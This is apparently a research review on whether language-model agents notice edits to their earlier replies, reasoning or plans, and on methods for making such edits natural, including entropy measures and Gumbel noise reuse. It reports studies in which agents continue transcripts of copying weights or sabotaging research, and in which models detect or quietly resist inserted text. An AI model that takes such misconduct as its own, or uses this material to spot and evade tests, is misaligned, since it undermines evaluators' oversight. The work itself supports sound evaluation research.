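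Warning Opus 4.5 that text might have been inserted raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was. But the warning also made the model less willing to stand by its own answers. In conversations where its earlier reply was unedited, its rate of apparent resistance rose from 1 to 12 percent. Similarly, an experiment that tells an executor its plan may have been altered no longer tests how the executor treats plans it has no reason to doubt.

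### Longer transcripts of agents at work

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 500 longer synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent used tools and did something clearly wrong, such as copying a model's weights without permission or sabotaging research. Each tested model continued one of them as if the earlier turns were its own. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said 88 percent of the time that it hadn't written those turns.

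That result is weaker evidence of detection than it looks, because there was no control. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 actually committing such misconduct, so they couldn't check whether it would disown its own actions just as readily. Recent models usually stopped the misconduct, and GPT-5.2 did so about 94 percent of the time, but most models pointed out that the earlier actions were wrong less than 10 percent of the time.

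The tests on ordinary work included controls. Six models produced transcripts of bug fixes, office tasks and everyday chats, and the researchers asked each model whether it had written a given transcript. They used a plain question about who had written the messages and a detailed one that explained how insertion works and listed possible signs of it. The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the models.

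| Model | Bug fixes, plain | Bug fixes, detailed | Chats, plain | Chats, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 86.3% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 58.2% | 74.0% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 46.2% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

Opus 4.5 was good at recognizing its own work on bug fixes but hardly better than chance on chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Opus 4.5's accuracy on bug fixes also fell to 52.2 percent when a different version of the question invited it to reason first. A model that could recognize its own work should be more consistent across tasks and versions of the question.

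Wang and colleagues traced some of the answers to cues unrelated to authorship, such as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had worked. When shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini replied, "I remember the whole thinking process." If an edit to a plan causes a run to fail, the model may disown the run because it failed, and a tester may mistakenly think the model noticed the edit.

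The other cue was formatting. Inspect, the software that replayed the transcripts, sometimes added tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The tags were hidden in the software's viewer but visible to the models, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing them lowered its attribution rate on chats from 34 to 10 percent and raised it on bug fixes by less than 10 points. Other software used to edit plans can cause the same problem, so only the raw text that reaches the model reliably shows what the edit changed.

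### When nobody asks

All of these detection rates come from asking the model directly. To see what models do when they aren't asked, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and replaced one of the assistant's replies in each with a reply from another source. They gave the edited conversations to 14 models and either asked how likely it was that someone had inserted the reply or just asked the models to continue.

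When asked to rate how suspicious replies were, Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling inserted replies from originals. It rated a randomly chosen inserted reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some older models did worse than guessing. When only asked to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its responses.

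In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the inserted reply was about a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of insertion at 100 percent when asked, but when it only had to continue the conversation, it offered support and did not mention the irrelevant reply.

Detecting that a reply was foreign and finding the foreign part were also different skills. The researchers asked the models to identify the inserted sentences and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.117, while GPT-4o-mini, which was worse than guessing at the first task, scored 0.545. In the LangChain example, Sonnet 4 identified one of four inserted sentences. If this is true of plans, an executor could become suspicious of a whole plan without knowing which step the tester had changed, and could then behave differently at steps the tester hadn't changed.

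An earlier post by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025), found that models seldom seemed to notice changes to their reasoning. In March 2026, *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, reported that the ability to recognize inserted text varied between models and datasets, was shallow and rarely appeared without prompting. Unprompted detection is still rare, so the later results look like a reversal only if "detect" means answering correctly when asked. Newer models do seem better at that, though the studies used different methods and are hard to compare directly.

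### Entropy and surprise

A model can also react to text in ways that don't show up in its choices or comments. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such reactions in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. The surprise of a token is high if the model thought it unlikely:

S = −log P(token)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the token. It is the average surprise the model should expect, given the probabilities p it assigns to all the possible tokens:

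H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Measured in nats, the units that natural logarithms give, the surprise is 0.11 for the first word and 2.30 for the second. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33. If both words were equally likely, the entropy would be 0.69.

G. and Lindsey report that entropy was three to four times lower when a model processed its own text than when it processed other text. In some of the comparisons behind this pattern, the texts differed in more than who wrote them. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages, which also differ from chat replies in content and format.

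They therefore ran a better-controlled comparison. Five models answered the same 20 questions, and then each model processed all five sets of answers in the same format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were that one model wrote unusually predictable text, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

The advantage grew with model size, from about zero in models with around 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats in those with around 70 billion. It also depended on post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Llama's base version, which hadn't had post-training, showed no such advantage for the assistant's answers.

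G. and Lindsey also compared copies of another model, OLMo-3 32B, saved at successive stages of training. After training on example conversations, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when that text appeared in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, the difference also appeared in the user's turn and in text with no chat format. Reinforcement learning then widened it. The first two stages don't train a model on text it generates as it learns, so a model evidently doesn't need that kind of training to respond differently to its own text.

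G. and Lindsey call a model's greater confidence after its own text "implicit recognition". "Recognition" may be too strong a word, since the model could be more confident simply because its own text contains fewer surprises. Their experiments support a mechanism of this kind.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

In one experiment, they kept the context fixed, added a single token and measured how the model's entropy changed. They tried tokens from very likely to fairly unlikely, and the results roughly followed a straight line:

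ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here ΔH is the change in the model's entropy, and (S − H) / H is how far the token's surprisal, S, exceeded the model's entropy, H, as a fraction of H. A token that was more surprising than expected left the model less certain about what came next, and the slope, a, was similar for chat prompts and web text.

The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative for chat prompts. So at the start of a reply, the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as its predictions implied. Its own words could therefore become increasingly predictable to it, while an unexpected word partly reverses the trend.

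The researchers tested whether surprise affects the entropy of Llama's output by intervening on a pattern in its activations that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy, and pushing them toward low surprise lowered it. A similar intervention on the pattern that tracked entropy itself hardly changed the output. This is good evidence that the model uses its representation of surprise, though such interventions can also put a network into states that no text would produce.

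Text can surprise a model by conflicting with what it was about to do, as well as by being oddly worded. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." In repeated runs, it chose the same topic much more often than its base version did, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before it began writing. They then started its reply with "Haggis is", which Llama had written when asked to describe haggis. Llama's entropy over the text that followed was higher after the open-ended prompt than after the request about haggis. The same was true in all eight subjects they tried, from sports to philosophers. The words were ordinary and Llama's own, so only their fit with the prompt could explain the difference.

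Natural wording is therefore not enough when editing a plan, because even an ordinary step could conflict with what the agent was about to do. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities could use entropy to check edits.

### Reports come from a different mechanism

Llama could also report insertions when asked. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50 percent chance that someone else had written the start of its reply, and had it answer a question and then give a verdict on whether this had happened. In five subjects where it could reliably detect the inserted opening, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

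The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the question and left its reply unchanged. For example, if the model had received the open-ended food prompt and an opening about haggis, they substituted the representation of the request to describe haggis. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight subjects, they could also get Llama to report an insertion that had never happened, by letting it choose a topic freely and then substituting the representation of a question about a different one.

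Llama's verdict therefore came from comparing its reply with what the question would have led it to write, not from remembering whether it had written the words. The substitution worked even when made after the reply was complete, just before the model began to analyze it. The part of the substitution along the patterns for surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict, and the rest reproduced the full effect. So whatever makes the model less certain after an opening it did not write is separate from what lets it report such an opening.

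This result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that detection and resistance can occur separately, but doesn't explain that finding. A model can be less certain about its wording and still follow the inserted text, so higher entropy is not the same as resistance. The experiment also used activation patching, which can put a model into unnatural states, and tested only one model, which was much less capable than the best available.

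Models' explanations of their verdicts may be incomplete. In one published transcript, Llama justified a correct verdict by describing the first sentence as more poetic than its usual tone. It didn't mention whether the topic matched the question, though the patching results suggest that its verdicts can depend on this. Opus 4.5's remarks about thinking tags and style may also leave out what it was responding to.

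### An agent's own plan and a plan it receives

Suppose a coding agent replies with a four-step plan, the user approves it, and a tester deletes step 2 from the reply before the agent continues. The transcript then presents the shortened plan as the agent's own words. These studies test this kind of situation, and the altered earlier replies are the closest match. Opus 4.5 flagged only 9 percent of those replies, but it resisted another 28 percent without flagging them. If agents treat plans the same way, the tester should expect some of them to restore the missing step without comment.

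Deleting the reproduction step goes against Devstral-small's usual routine but is closer to what GPT-5 mini already does. If Devstral-small writes the reproduction test anyway, that doesn't show it noticed the edit, because it might do the same with a natural plan that never contained the step. Resistance that comes from habit is part of how a model ordinarily treats plans. It is misleading only if the tester takes it as evidence that the agent ignores plans in general or recognized that it was being tested.

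When a plan arrives in a user message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), the executor has no reason to treat it as its own writing. The rates at which models recognize altered text as "not me" therefore don't apply to these plans, and they aren't evidence that executors detect edits to instructions.

The remaining issue is how odd the plan is compared with the plans the executor ordinarily receives. The experiment with replaced replies is the most relevant here. The tested models wrote none of those conversations, so a model could do well only by noticing that one reply didn't fit with its neighbors. A spliced plan offers the same kind of cue, but a single short step gives an executor much less to compare than the whole replies those models judged.

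In G. and Lindsey's comparisons, Llama had lower entropy on its own text even when that text appeared in the user's turn. A plan written by an identical model may therefore be more predictable to an executor than one written by a person, although both arrive as input. If a tester compares model-written plans with handwritten replacements, this difference in predictability could explain some of the difference in behavior. Nobody has shown that a difference in entropy of this size changes what an agent does, and G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose contexts mix their own words with files and tool output.

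Software can also mix the two cases. An agent might write a plan to a file, and a developer might then edit the plan and tell the agent to follow it. If the original is still in the conversation, the agent can find the changes by comparing the two versions, without having to recognize anyone's style. If the software has removed the original or starts a new session, the agent has only the edited version. A report on such a test should therefore specify whose turn the plan appeared in and whether an earlier version was still in the context.

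## Studies that change the plans given to agents

Studies of inserted reasoning give only indirect evidence about how models respond to edited plans. A few studies test this more directly by changing the plan an agent works from, or the history that contains it, and observing what the agent does.

Changing an agent's plan may change its behavior for three main reasons. The change may remove information the agent needed or add false information. The new plan may conflict with trained habits, meaning how the model does the task without a plan. Or the plan may look unnatural, so that the agent ignores, repairs or distrusts it, or breaks down.

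These explanations make different predictions. If lost information causes the harm, a plan with even less information should do at least as much harm. If the models' habits cause it, models with different habits should react differently to the same text, in ways that can be predicted from how they behave without a plan. If unnatural text causes it, a change that keeps the useful content should also do harm, and stranger text should usually do more.

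### Eight versions of one plan

Liu and colleagues analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, most of them on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. They gave GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small eight versions of the instructions:

- the standard plan (locate, reproduce, patch, validate)
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with existing tests to run at the start and the end
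- the standard plan with a summary of changes at the end
- the standard plan with reproduction moved after the patch
- the standard plan, unchanged but repeated every five steps

They then converted each run into a sequence of phases and compared it with the plan:

coverage = planned phases performed / planned phases

order = planned phases in the right relative order / planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / all phases planned or performed

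compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

For example, an agent with the standard plan might reproduce the bug first, then locate the code, patch it and validate the patch. Coverage and fidelity are then both 1. Order is 3/4, because three of the four phases are still in sequence, so compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

The compliance score can also change when the agent's behavior doesn't. An agent that always does the four standard phases in order has a compliance of 1 with the standard plan. If a tester deletes the reproduction phase from the plan, the same behavior has a fidelity of 3/4 and a compliance of 0.91.

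GPT-5 mini's fidelity fell from 0.82 to about 0.76 when Liu and colleagues deleted the reproduction phase from the plan. GPT-5 mini often runs a project's existing tests, which the standard plan doesn't ask for. One extra phase gives a fidelity of 4/5 with a four-phase plan and 3/4 with a three-phase plan, so arithmetic could account for nearly all of the fall. The diagrams of the order in which agents moved between phases are better evidence that GPT-5 mini restored the missing phase. Devstral-small's fidelity fell from 0.80 to 0.53 in the runs that solved the bug, which is too much for arithmetic alone to explain.

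Results also varied when the plan was not edited. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 213 of the 500 bugs in some runs but not in others. Compliance stayed nearly the same when they looked only at the other 287 bugs, whose outcomes were stable.

### Conflict with trained habits

The clearest evidence of habit comes from the reordered plan, which put patching the code before writing a reproduction test. Devstral-small usually writes the test first when it has no plan, and it mostly still did so with this plan. In the runs that solved the bug, its order score was 0.75, the score an agent gets by keeping the old order.

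DeepSeek-V3, which usually patches a bug right after locating it, often followed the new order. It solved 196 bugs instead of 191, but this small gain disappeared among bugs with stable outcomes. Both models received the same text, so the plan's strangeness can't by itself explain why only one of them followed it, whereas their usual behavior predicts the difference.

The plan that includes running existing tests fits the same pattern. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests unprompted, and their success rates hardly fell. DeepSeek-V3 did noticeably worse. Liu and colleagues think that the long test output early in the run led it to work on setting up the test environment instead of fixing the bug. If so, the harm came from carrying out an unfamiliar step, and the plan's wording contributed little.

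The effect of deleting a phase is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. Lost information can't fully explain this, because having no plan removes more information. A more likely reason is that a model without a plan follows its whole usual routine, whereas a plan that omits reproduction suggests that a reproduction test isn't wanted. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote tests less consistently under that plan, which fits this explanation.

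The edited plan's unnaturalness could have contributed to the harm, because its validation phase still refers to the missing test. The harm also depended on the model. GPT-5 mini normally uses validation to catch and fix bad patches, and it did much worse when the plan omitted that phase. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse.

The standard plan sometimes caused failures. Among bugs with stable outcomes, each model failed on between 4 and 16 with the standard plan but solved them without a plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without a plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the solution in training.

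In these experiments, any version other than the standard plan may both go against a model's routine and be unfamiliar to it as text. Several coding agents use a plan like the standard one, and the models may have trained on successful runs that followed it. The runs without a plan show the model's routine, but they don't show how familiar each version is to the model.

### Departures from unedited plans

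Agents also depart from unedited plans, even ones they wrote themselves, which are unlikely to be out of distribution for them. Oota and colleagues found that models followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the three models followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven.

Having more steps to miss only partly explains why agents keep to longer plans less often. One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B, kept to 36.5 percent of plans with four or five steps. If it had the same independent chance of completing every step, it would have kept to about 23 percent of plans with six or seven steps, but it kept to only 9.5 percent. Longer plans may go with harder tasks, and they give the agent more chances to react to something unexpected.

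An agent may therefore follow a truncated plan more closely simply because it is shorter. A fair test compares it with natural plans of the same length for equally difficult tasks. Difficulty matters for SWE-agent too. Liu and colleagues found that its compliance averaged 13 percent lower on 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

The measurements of Oota and colleagues are also fairly rough. Their software used rules to match planned steps to actions, and its results agreed only modestly with the judgments of two human annotators. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35, so people also find it hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan.

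The success rate also doesn't show whether an agent used its plan. Across four benchmarks and three models, adding a self-written plan to the same basic agent changed its success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points. If an edit to such a plan lowered success by 20 points, the cause would probably not be the loss of useful information, because agents with no plan at all did at most 4.4 points worse. False information, a misleading omission, or the agent reacting badly to the text would be more plausible causes.

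### Side effects of changing the text

DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands in 349 cases without the reproduction phase and in 413 with the added summary. These errors look most like a bad reaction to changed text. Lost information and a conflict with habits don't explain them well, because the summary removed no information, came after all the useful work, and made little difference to the other three models.

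Liu and colleagues don't report how many runs broke down with the standard plan, so the effect of the edits on breakdowns can only be estimated roughly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 197 of the 500 bugs (39.4 percent) with the standard plan. If no run that broke down solved its bug, at most 303 runs broke down with that plan, and breakdowns rose by at least 46 after one edit and 110 after the other. This limit fails if some agents patched the code correctly before breaking down and received credit for it.

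The coverage scores suggest that strange steps aren't the only cause. The table shows the average share of planned phases that DeepSeek-R1 performed.

| Version of the plan | Runs that solved the bug | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Without reproduction | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Without validation | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Reproduction after the patch | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.61 | 0.28 |

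The last version repeats the plan without adding or removing steps. DeepSeek-R1's unsuccessful runs covered only 28 percent of the plan in this version, compared with 68 percent when the plan appeared once. These runs may have ended early for the same reason as the others, although Liu and colleagues report that repeating the plan improved success rates across the models.

DeepSeek-R1 may be sensitive to almost any change in its instructions, or the runs with the standard plan may have differed from the later ones in some other way. A sham edit could help distinguish these possibilities. For now, the breakdowns are good evidence that a harmless change can coincide with a large effect, but weak evidence that unnatural plans cause such effects. If the edits did cause the breakdowns, they would be the equivalent of pernicious divergence in activation patching.

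Mehta and Datta found a clearer side effect, in a model's internal states. Their agents worked in ALFWorld. Before the agent's second action, the researchers asked it to write a plan, and both the request and the plan stayed in the conversation. They then replayed the same actions and observations without this exchange and measured how far apart the two internal states were just before each action:

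contrast = 1 − cos(state with the exchange, state without it)

For Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast across 15 layers fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, a factor of 4.1. In a smaller Llama model, the contrast fell by a factor of 5.6. Before the plan, when the two histories were still identical, the contrast was below 10⁻⁸, so the replay procedure added almost nothing to it.

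Mehta and Datta caution that the fall doesn't mean the model forgot the plan, despite the paper's title, *Plans Fade Fast*. After the first action, both histories contain the agent's recorded thoughts from the run with the plan. These thoughts may repeat parts of the plan, so the model may see some of it even without the exchange. In an exploratory test with a different model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time to about 0.13.

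Either of the two histories could be the unnatural one. The researchers interrupted the agent to ask for a plan, so removing that exchange makes the conversation look more like an ordinary run. But the agent's later thoughts may then refer to a plan that is missing from the conversation.

Reasoning models made the problem worse, because they repeat more of the plan in their reasoning. To remove these repetitions, the researchers deleted the reasoning blocks from the history without the plan, the one-sided edit that produced a contrast of 0.0199 before any plan existed. (The figure of 10⁻⁸ comes from the main Llama experiment, so the two numbers don't measure the same model before and after an edit.)

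In five other pairs of runs, they deleted the reasoning from both histories. The contrast was then zero before the plan and averaged 0.031 at the second action after it. Deleting the reasoning from only one history had therefore created a difference about two-thirds that large. This ratio is approximate because the runs were separate and few, but an artifact of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the plan.

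### Missing and false information

An agent's internal states can change without changing what it achieves. In another ALFWorld experiment, Mehta and Datta shortened the agent's history while it worked, as software often does when a conversation gets too long. They ran each version 150 times.

| What the agent could see | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and four latest messages | 22.0% |
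| The same, plus the plan exchange | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus occasional plan reminders | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan didn't help, so losing it probably wasn't the main problem. The agent had also lost its earlier observations and actions, and without them it may not have known what it had already tried. The shortened histories might also have looked unnatural, and this experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the lost information.

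Lost information is easier to identify in a case from Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, a study of how agents cope with faulty inputs. An agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The correct calculation multiplied the target's earnings by the difference between two valuation multiples, the buyer's own and the one it paid:

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

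The researchers deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from a plan sketch in the earlier conversation. The agent calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported 2,097.0 million, which is the purchase price. The multiple still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could read, but the agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure mentioned in its procedure. It evidently followed the incomplete plan closely, and nothing suggests that it found the plan strange.

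False information can have large effects too. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapping the object names in a robot-control model's own reasoning lowered its success rate by 20.8 percentage points.

Under a corrupted instruction, the model recovered 47.8 points with reasoning it had written itself when given the correct instruction. All ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. Of the paper's two results, only the 20.8-point loss came from altered wording.

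The altered wording was often strange because the program replaced names without adjusting the text around them. A passage about a stove became one about finding the knob on some cream cheese to "turn the cream cheese on", which neither a person nor the model would be likely to write.

Several results suggest that the false names did more harm than the strangeness of the text. The researchers made the same kind of swap in all four sets of tasks. In the original software environment, it lowered performance by 19.3 points in the set where only language determined the goal, but by 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three, where the scene or a fixed type of task determined much of the goal. If the model had just been confused by strange text, the drops should have been more similar across the sets.

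The researchers also watched five recorded attempts at turning on the stove. In three, the swapped text named an object that wasn't in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot handled that instead. All five texts were about equally odd, which suggests that their content explains the difference in behavior, though five attempts at one task are very little evidence.

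Comparisons with other corruptions give mixed evidence on whether the name swap did harm because its wording was odd. The swap did more damage than random tokens, which are much less natural, so strangeness alone doesn't determine the harm. But it also did more damage than plausible but wrong reasoning written by a language model. Those rewrites may have misdirected the robot less consistently, or the swap's odd wording may have added some harm.

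The software also duplicated the markers at the beginning and end of the reasoning whenever the researchers inserted it, whereas ordinary runs had only one set. This applies to both the 20.8-point loss and the 47.8-point recovery. In a check at a single moment, reinserting the model's own unchanged reasoning altered the next action by at most 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component. The doubled markers contain no information about which object to use, so they don't explain the direction of the recovery, but they could have changed its size.

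Habits learned in training explain little in this experiment, because the ten main tasks share one scene and no single routine would complete them all. The paper also mentions a result closer to plan editing. Another robot-control model, CoTinyVLA, works from a plan for the whole task, and corrupting or emptying that plan lowers its success rate.

### Plans rewritten in their author's voice

Xu and colleagues had a language model write their changes because, unlike a script that swaps names, it can repair the surrounding sentences. The model wrote in the voice of the original writer. For plans, it played the engineer who had drafted the plan and was revising the notes. It had to match the original style, keep the formatting valid and avoid words such as "fake" or "injected".

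The model changed the plan in one of three ways. It left out something essential, such as a step or the name of a tool; introduced a mistake, such as the wrong name for an action; or kept every correct step and added at least 300 words of unrelated tutorials and tool lists. A second model then checked that only the intended text had changed, that the goal was the same, that the agent could still complete the task, and that the task would run.

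These precautions should prevent the crudest artifacts, such as a plan that mentions a knob on some cream cheese. They don't establish that the plans are natural, because none of the checks measures how likely the usual planner would be to write them. The model is also told to write a version that careless agents will follow but careful ones will find suspicious, so the edited plans are meant to contain a flaw that an agent can notice.

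Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon covers tasks in everyday software. They separately changed plans and other procedures, user requests, earlier conversation and tool descriptions. Scores fell by an average of 21.8 percent on APEX-Agents and 26.4 percent on Toolathlon, relative to the unaltered tasks.

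On APEX-Agents, changes to procedures reduced performance the most, and redundant text reduced it more than missing or incorrect text. Since redundant text removes nothing, lost information can't be the whole explanation. An agent may lose track of the useful steps among 300 irrelevant words, even if those words read naturally. We can't tell from the results how much habit contributed, because none of the changes removes the whole procedure to test what the agent would do without it.

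Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one. Of these records, 27 contain no statement that anything might be wrong, and none contains a suspicion that someone had altered the input. In 13 cases, the model's first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the edits looked natural, because the audit covered only failures and so left out any run in which the model noticed a problem and recovered. Models also rarely mention tampering unless asked, so their silence is weak evidence that the text seemed normal to them.

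The lengths of the runs are weak evidence about whether agents distrusted their plans. An agent that did would probably check more and take longer. After changes to procedures, the median run used 0.93 times as many tool calls and 0.95 times as many turns as the matching run on the original task, so a typical agent showed no sign of extra caution. A few runs got stuck in long loops, but these were more common after changes to the earlier conversation or after incorrect information of any kind.

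Obvious changes can do less harm than subtle ones. When Xu and colleagues examined changes to tool descriptions for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. They suggest this is because a false description produces no error message, whereas an agent can detect or work around a missing tool. The ranking is uncertain because the groups had only 19 to 23 cases each and contained different tasks. If the same is true of plans, an obvious edit could make an agent seem to rely on its plan less than it does, because the agent would notice the problem and work around it.

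### The missing comparison

A brief literature search found no study that gave the same executor both manually edited plans and alternatives resampled from its usual planner. Macar and colleagues made that comparison, but for single sentences in a model's reasoning rather than whole plans.

SWE-agent isn't well suited to this because it has no planner to sample plans from. In *AgentPerturb*, a model told to introduce flaws rewrote the plans, so they aren't samples of what a planner ordinarily writes. In the experiments by Oota and colleagues, which come closest, models wrote a plan for each task and ran every task with three random seeds. This can produce several natural plans for the same executor, but the researchers didn't edit any of them.

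## How to separate a plan's content from its unnaturalness

To find out how much of an edit's effect comes from unnatural text, a tester needs plans that lack the same step but were made in different ways. For example, the last step of the bug-fixing plan is to validate the patch. The tester removes this step and counts how often the executor validates the patch anyway. There are at least six ways to make a plan without that step, and each can also change something else.

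### Ways to leave out a step

Deleting the line by hand keeps every other word the same, which none of the other methods guarantees. But step 2 still has the executor write a failing test, and the plan now never mentions that test again. An attentive executor could infer that something is missing.

The tester can instead change one step and have the planner rewrite everything after it, much as Khanzadeh did with an agent's reasoning. The later steps then fit the change, but the changed step may still be one the planner would never write. This method works badly at the end of a plan. If the tester cuts the plan after step 3 and lets the planner continue, the planner will usually write the validation step again. The tester could keep resampling until that step no longer appears, as Macar and colleagues did with sentences of reasoning.

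Resampling whole plans from the usual planner and keeping only those without a validation step avoids both problems. However, the remaining plans may lack other steps too.

Telling the planner not to include validation is quicker. The tester can get as many plans as needed, and they will usually be coherent. But a planner told to omit validation may write a different plan from one that left it out unprompted. It may mention the ban ("no tests, as requested"), which gives the executor an instruction that the other plans don't contain. It may also compensate by adding a careful review of the code. The comparison is fairer if the tester instructs the planner in both arms, to include validation in one and to leave it out in the other.

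A model can also rewrite a finished plan. Xu and colleagues had one model do this, then had a second check that the task was still solvable. Rewriting can fix inconsistencies left by a deletion, but it may also introduce the rewriter's own style, so the model that usually writes the plans is probably the best rewriter.

Rewriters can fail to make the change at all. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, had models revise student writing to earn a particular score while staying close to the original. They measured similarity from 0 to 1, and also how well the requested scores agreed with those from a separate grading model (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Llama-3.1-8B revised student summaries in two of the ways they tried:

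- When it identified the phrases responsible for the old score and replaced only those, similarity was 0.50 but agreement was only 0.10.
- When it saw examples of writing at each score level, agreement rose to 0.33 but similarity fell to 0.31.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, reached 0.55 for similarity and 0.43 for agreement by replacing phrases. A tester who asks for the smallest possible change to a plan should therefore check that the edit actually removed the step.

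### Reusing the planner's random choices

Two plans for the same bug can name different files or have different numbers of steps just by chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) describes a way to hold that randomness fixed, so a tester can ask what a particular text would have looked like if something about the model had been different.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler then picks one at random. The Gumbel-max trick separates the model's calculation from the randomness. The sampler draws a random number g for each token from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), adds it to the token's log probability, and picks the token v with the highest total:

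next token = argmax over v of [log P(v) + g(v)]

Over many draws, this picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. But the tester can now save the random numbers, or noise, and use them again:

1. The planner writes a plan, and the tester saves the noise at every position.
2. The tester changes the prompt, for example by adding that the user will do the testing.
3. The planner writes a new plan with the saved noise, again picking the highest total at each position.
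4. If the new plan is longer than the original, the sampler draws fresh noise for the rest.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the planner has just written the step for patching the code and can continue with "validate" or "submit".

| Prompt | Next word | Probability | Log probability | Saved noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | validate | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
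| Original | submit | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.20 | −0.41 |
| Changed | validate | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Changed | submit | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

With the same saved noise, the planner writes "validate" under the original prompt and "submit" under the changed one. If the changed prompt had made "validate" more likely relative to "submit", that noise would certainly have produced "validate" again. This property, called counterfactual stability, tends to keep the new plan close to the old one.

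If a plan already exists and nobody saved the noise, the tester can infer noise that would have produced it. At each position in the plan, the procedure draws a random winning total for the token that appears there, draws a lower total for every other token in the vocabulary, and subtracts each token's log probability from its total to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same plan, so repeating the procedure can give several counterfactual plans.

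Reusing a random seed doesn't give each position its original noise if the edited input has a different number of tokens. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token.

To test the method, they changed one token in each of many answers to 2,000 questions and had the model regenerate the rest. For both models they tried, the new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the saved noise than when they used fresh noise. A small edit could still change later text. When they renamed the captain in a short story from Lyra to Maeve, the new version began the same way but ended happily instead of sadly.

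Shared noise gives each original plan a closely matched partner, so fewer accidental differences separate the two. It doesn't make the plans more natural, because over many draws the planner writes the same range of plans under the changed prompt whether the noise is saved or fresh.

Even so, the partner can differ in unintended ways. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a small model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome, then reused the sampling noise from sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 percent of the new sentences mentioned Rome as the location, and other details also changed. In one pair, the museum's founding changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. These changes could be side effects of the edit or result from associations between the city and such details. A plan that loses its validation step could lose related steps in the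 same way.

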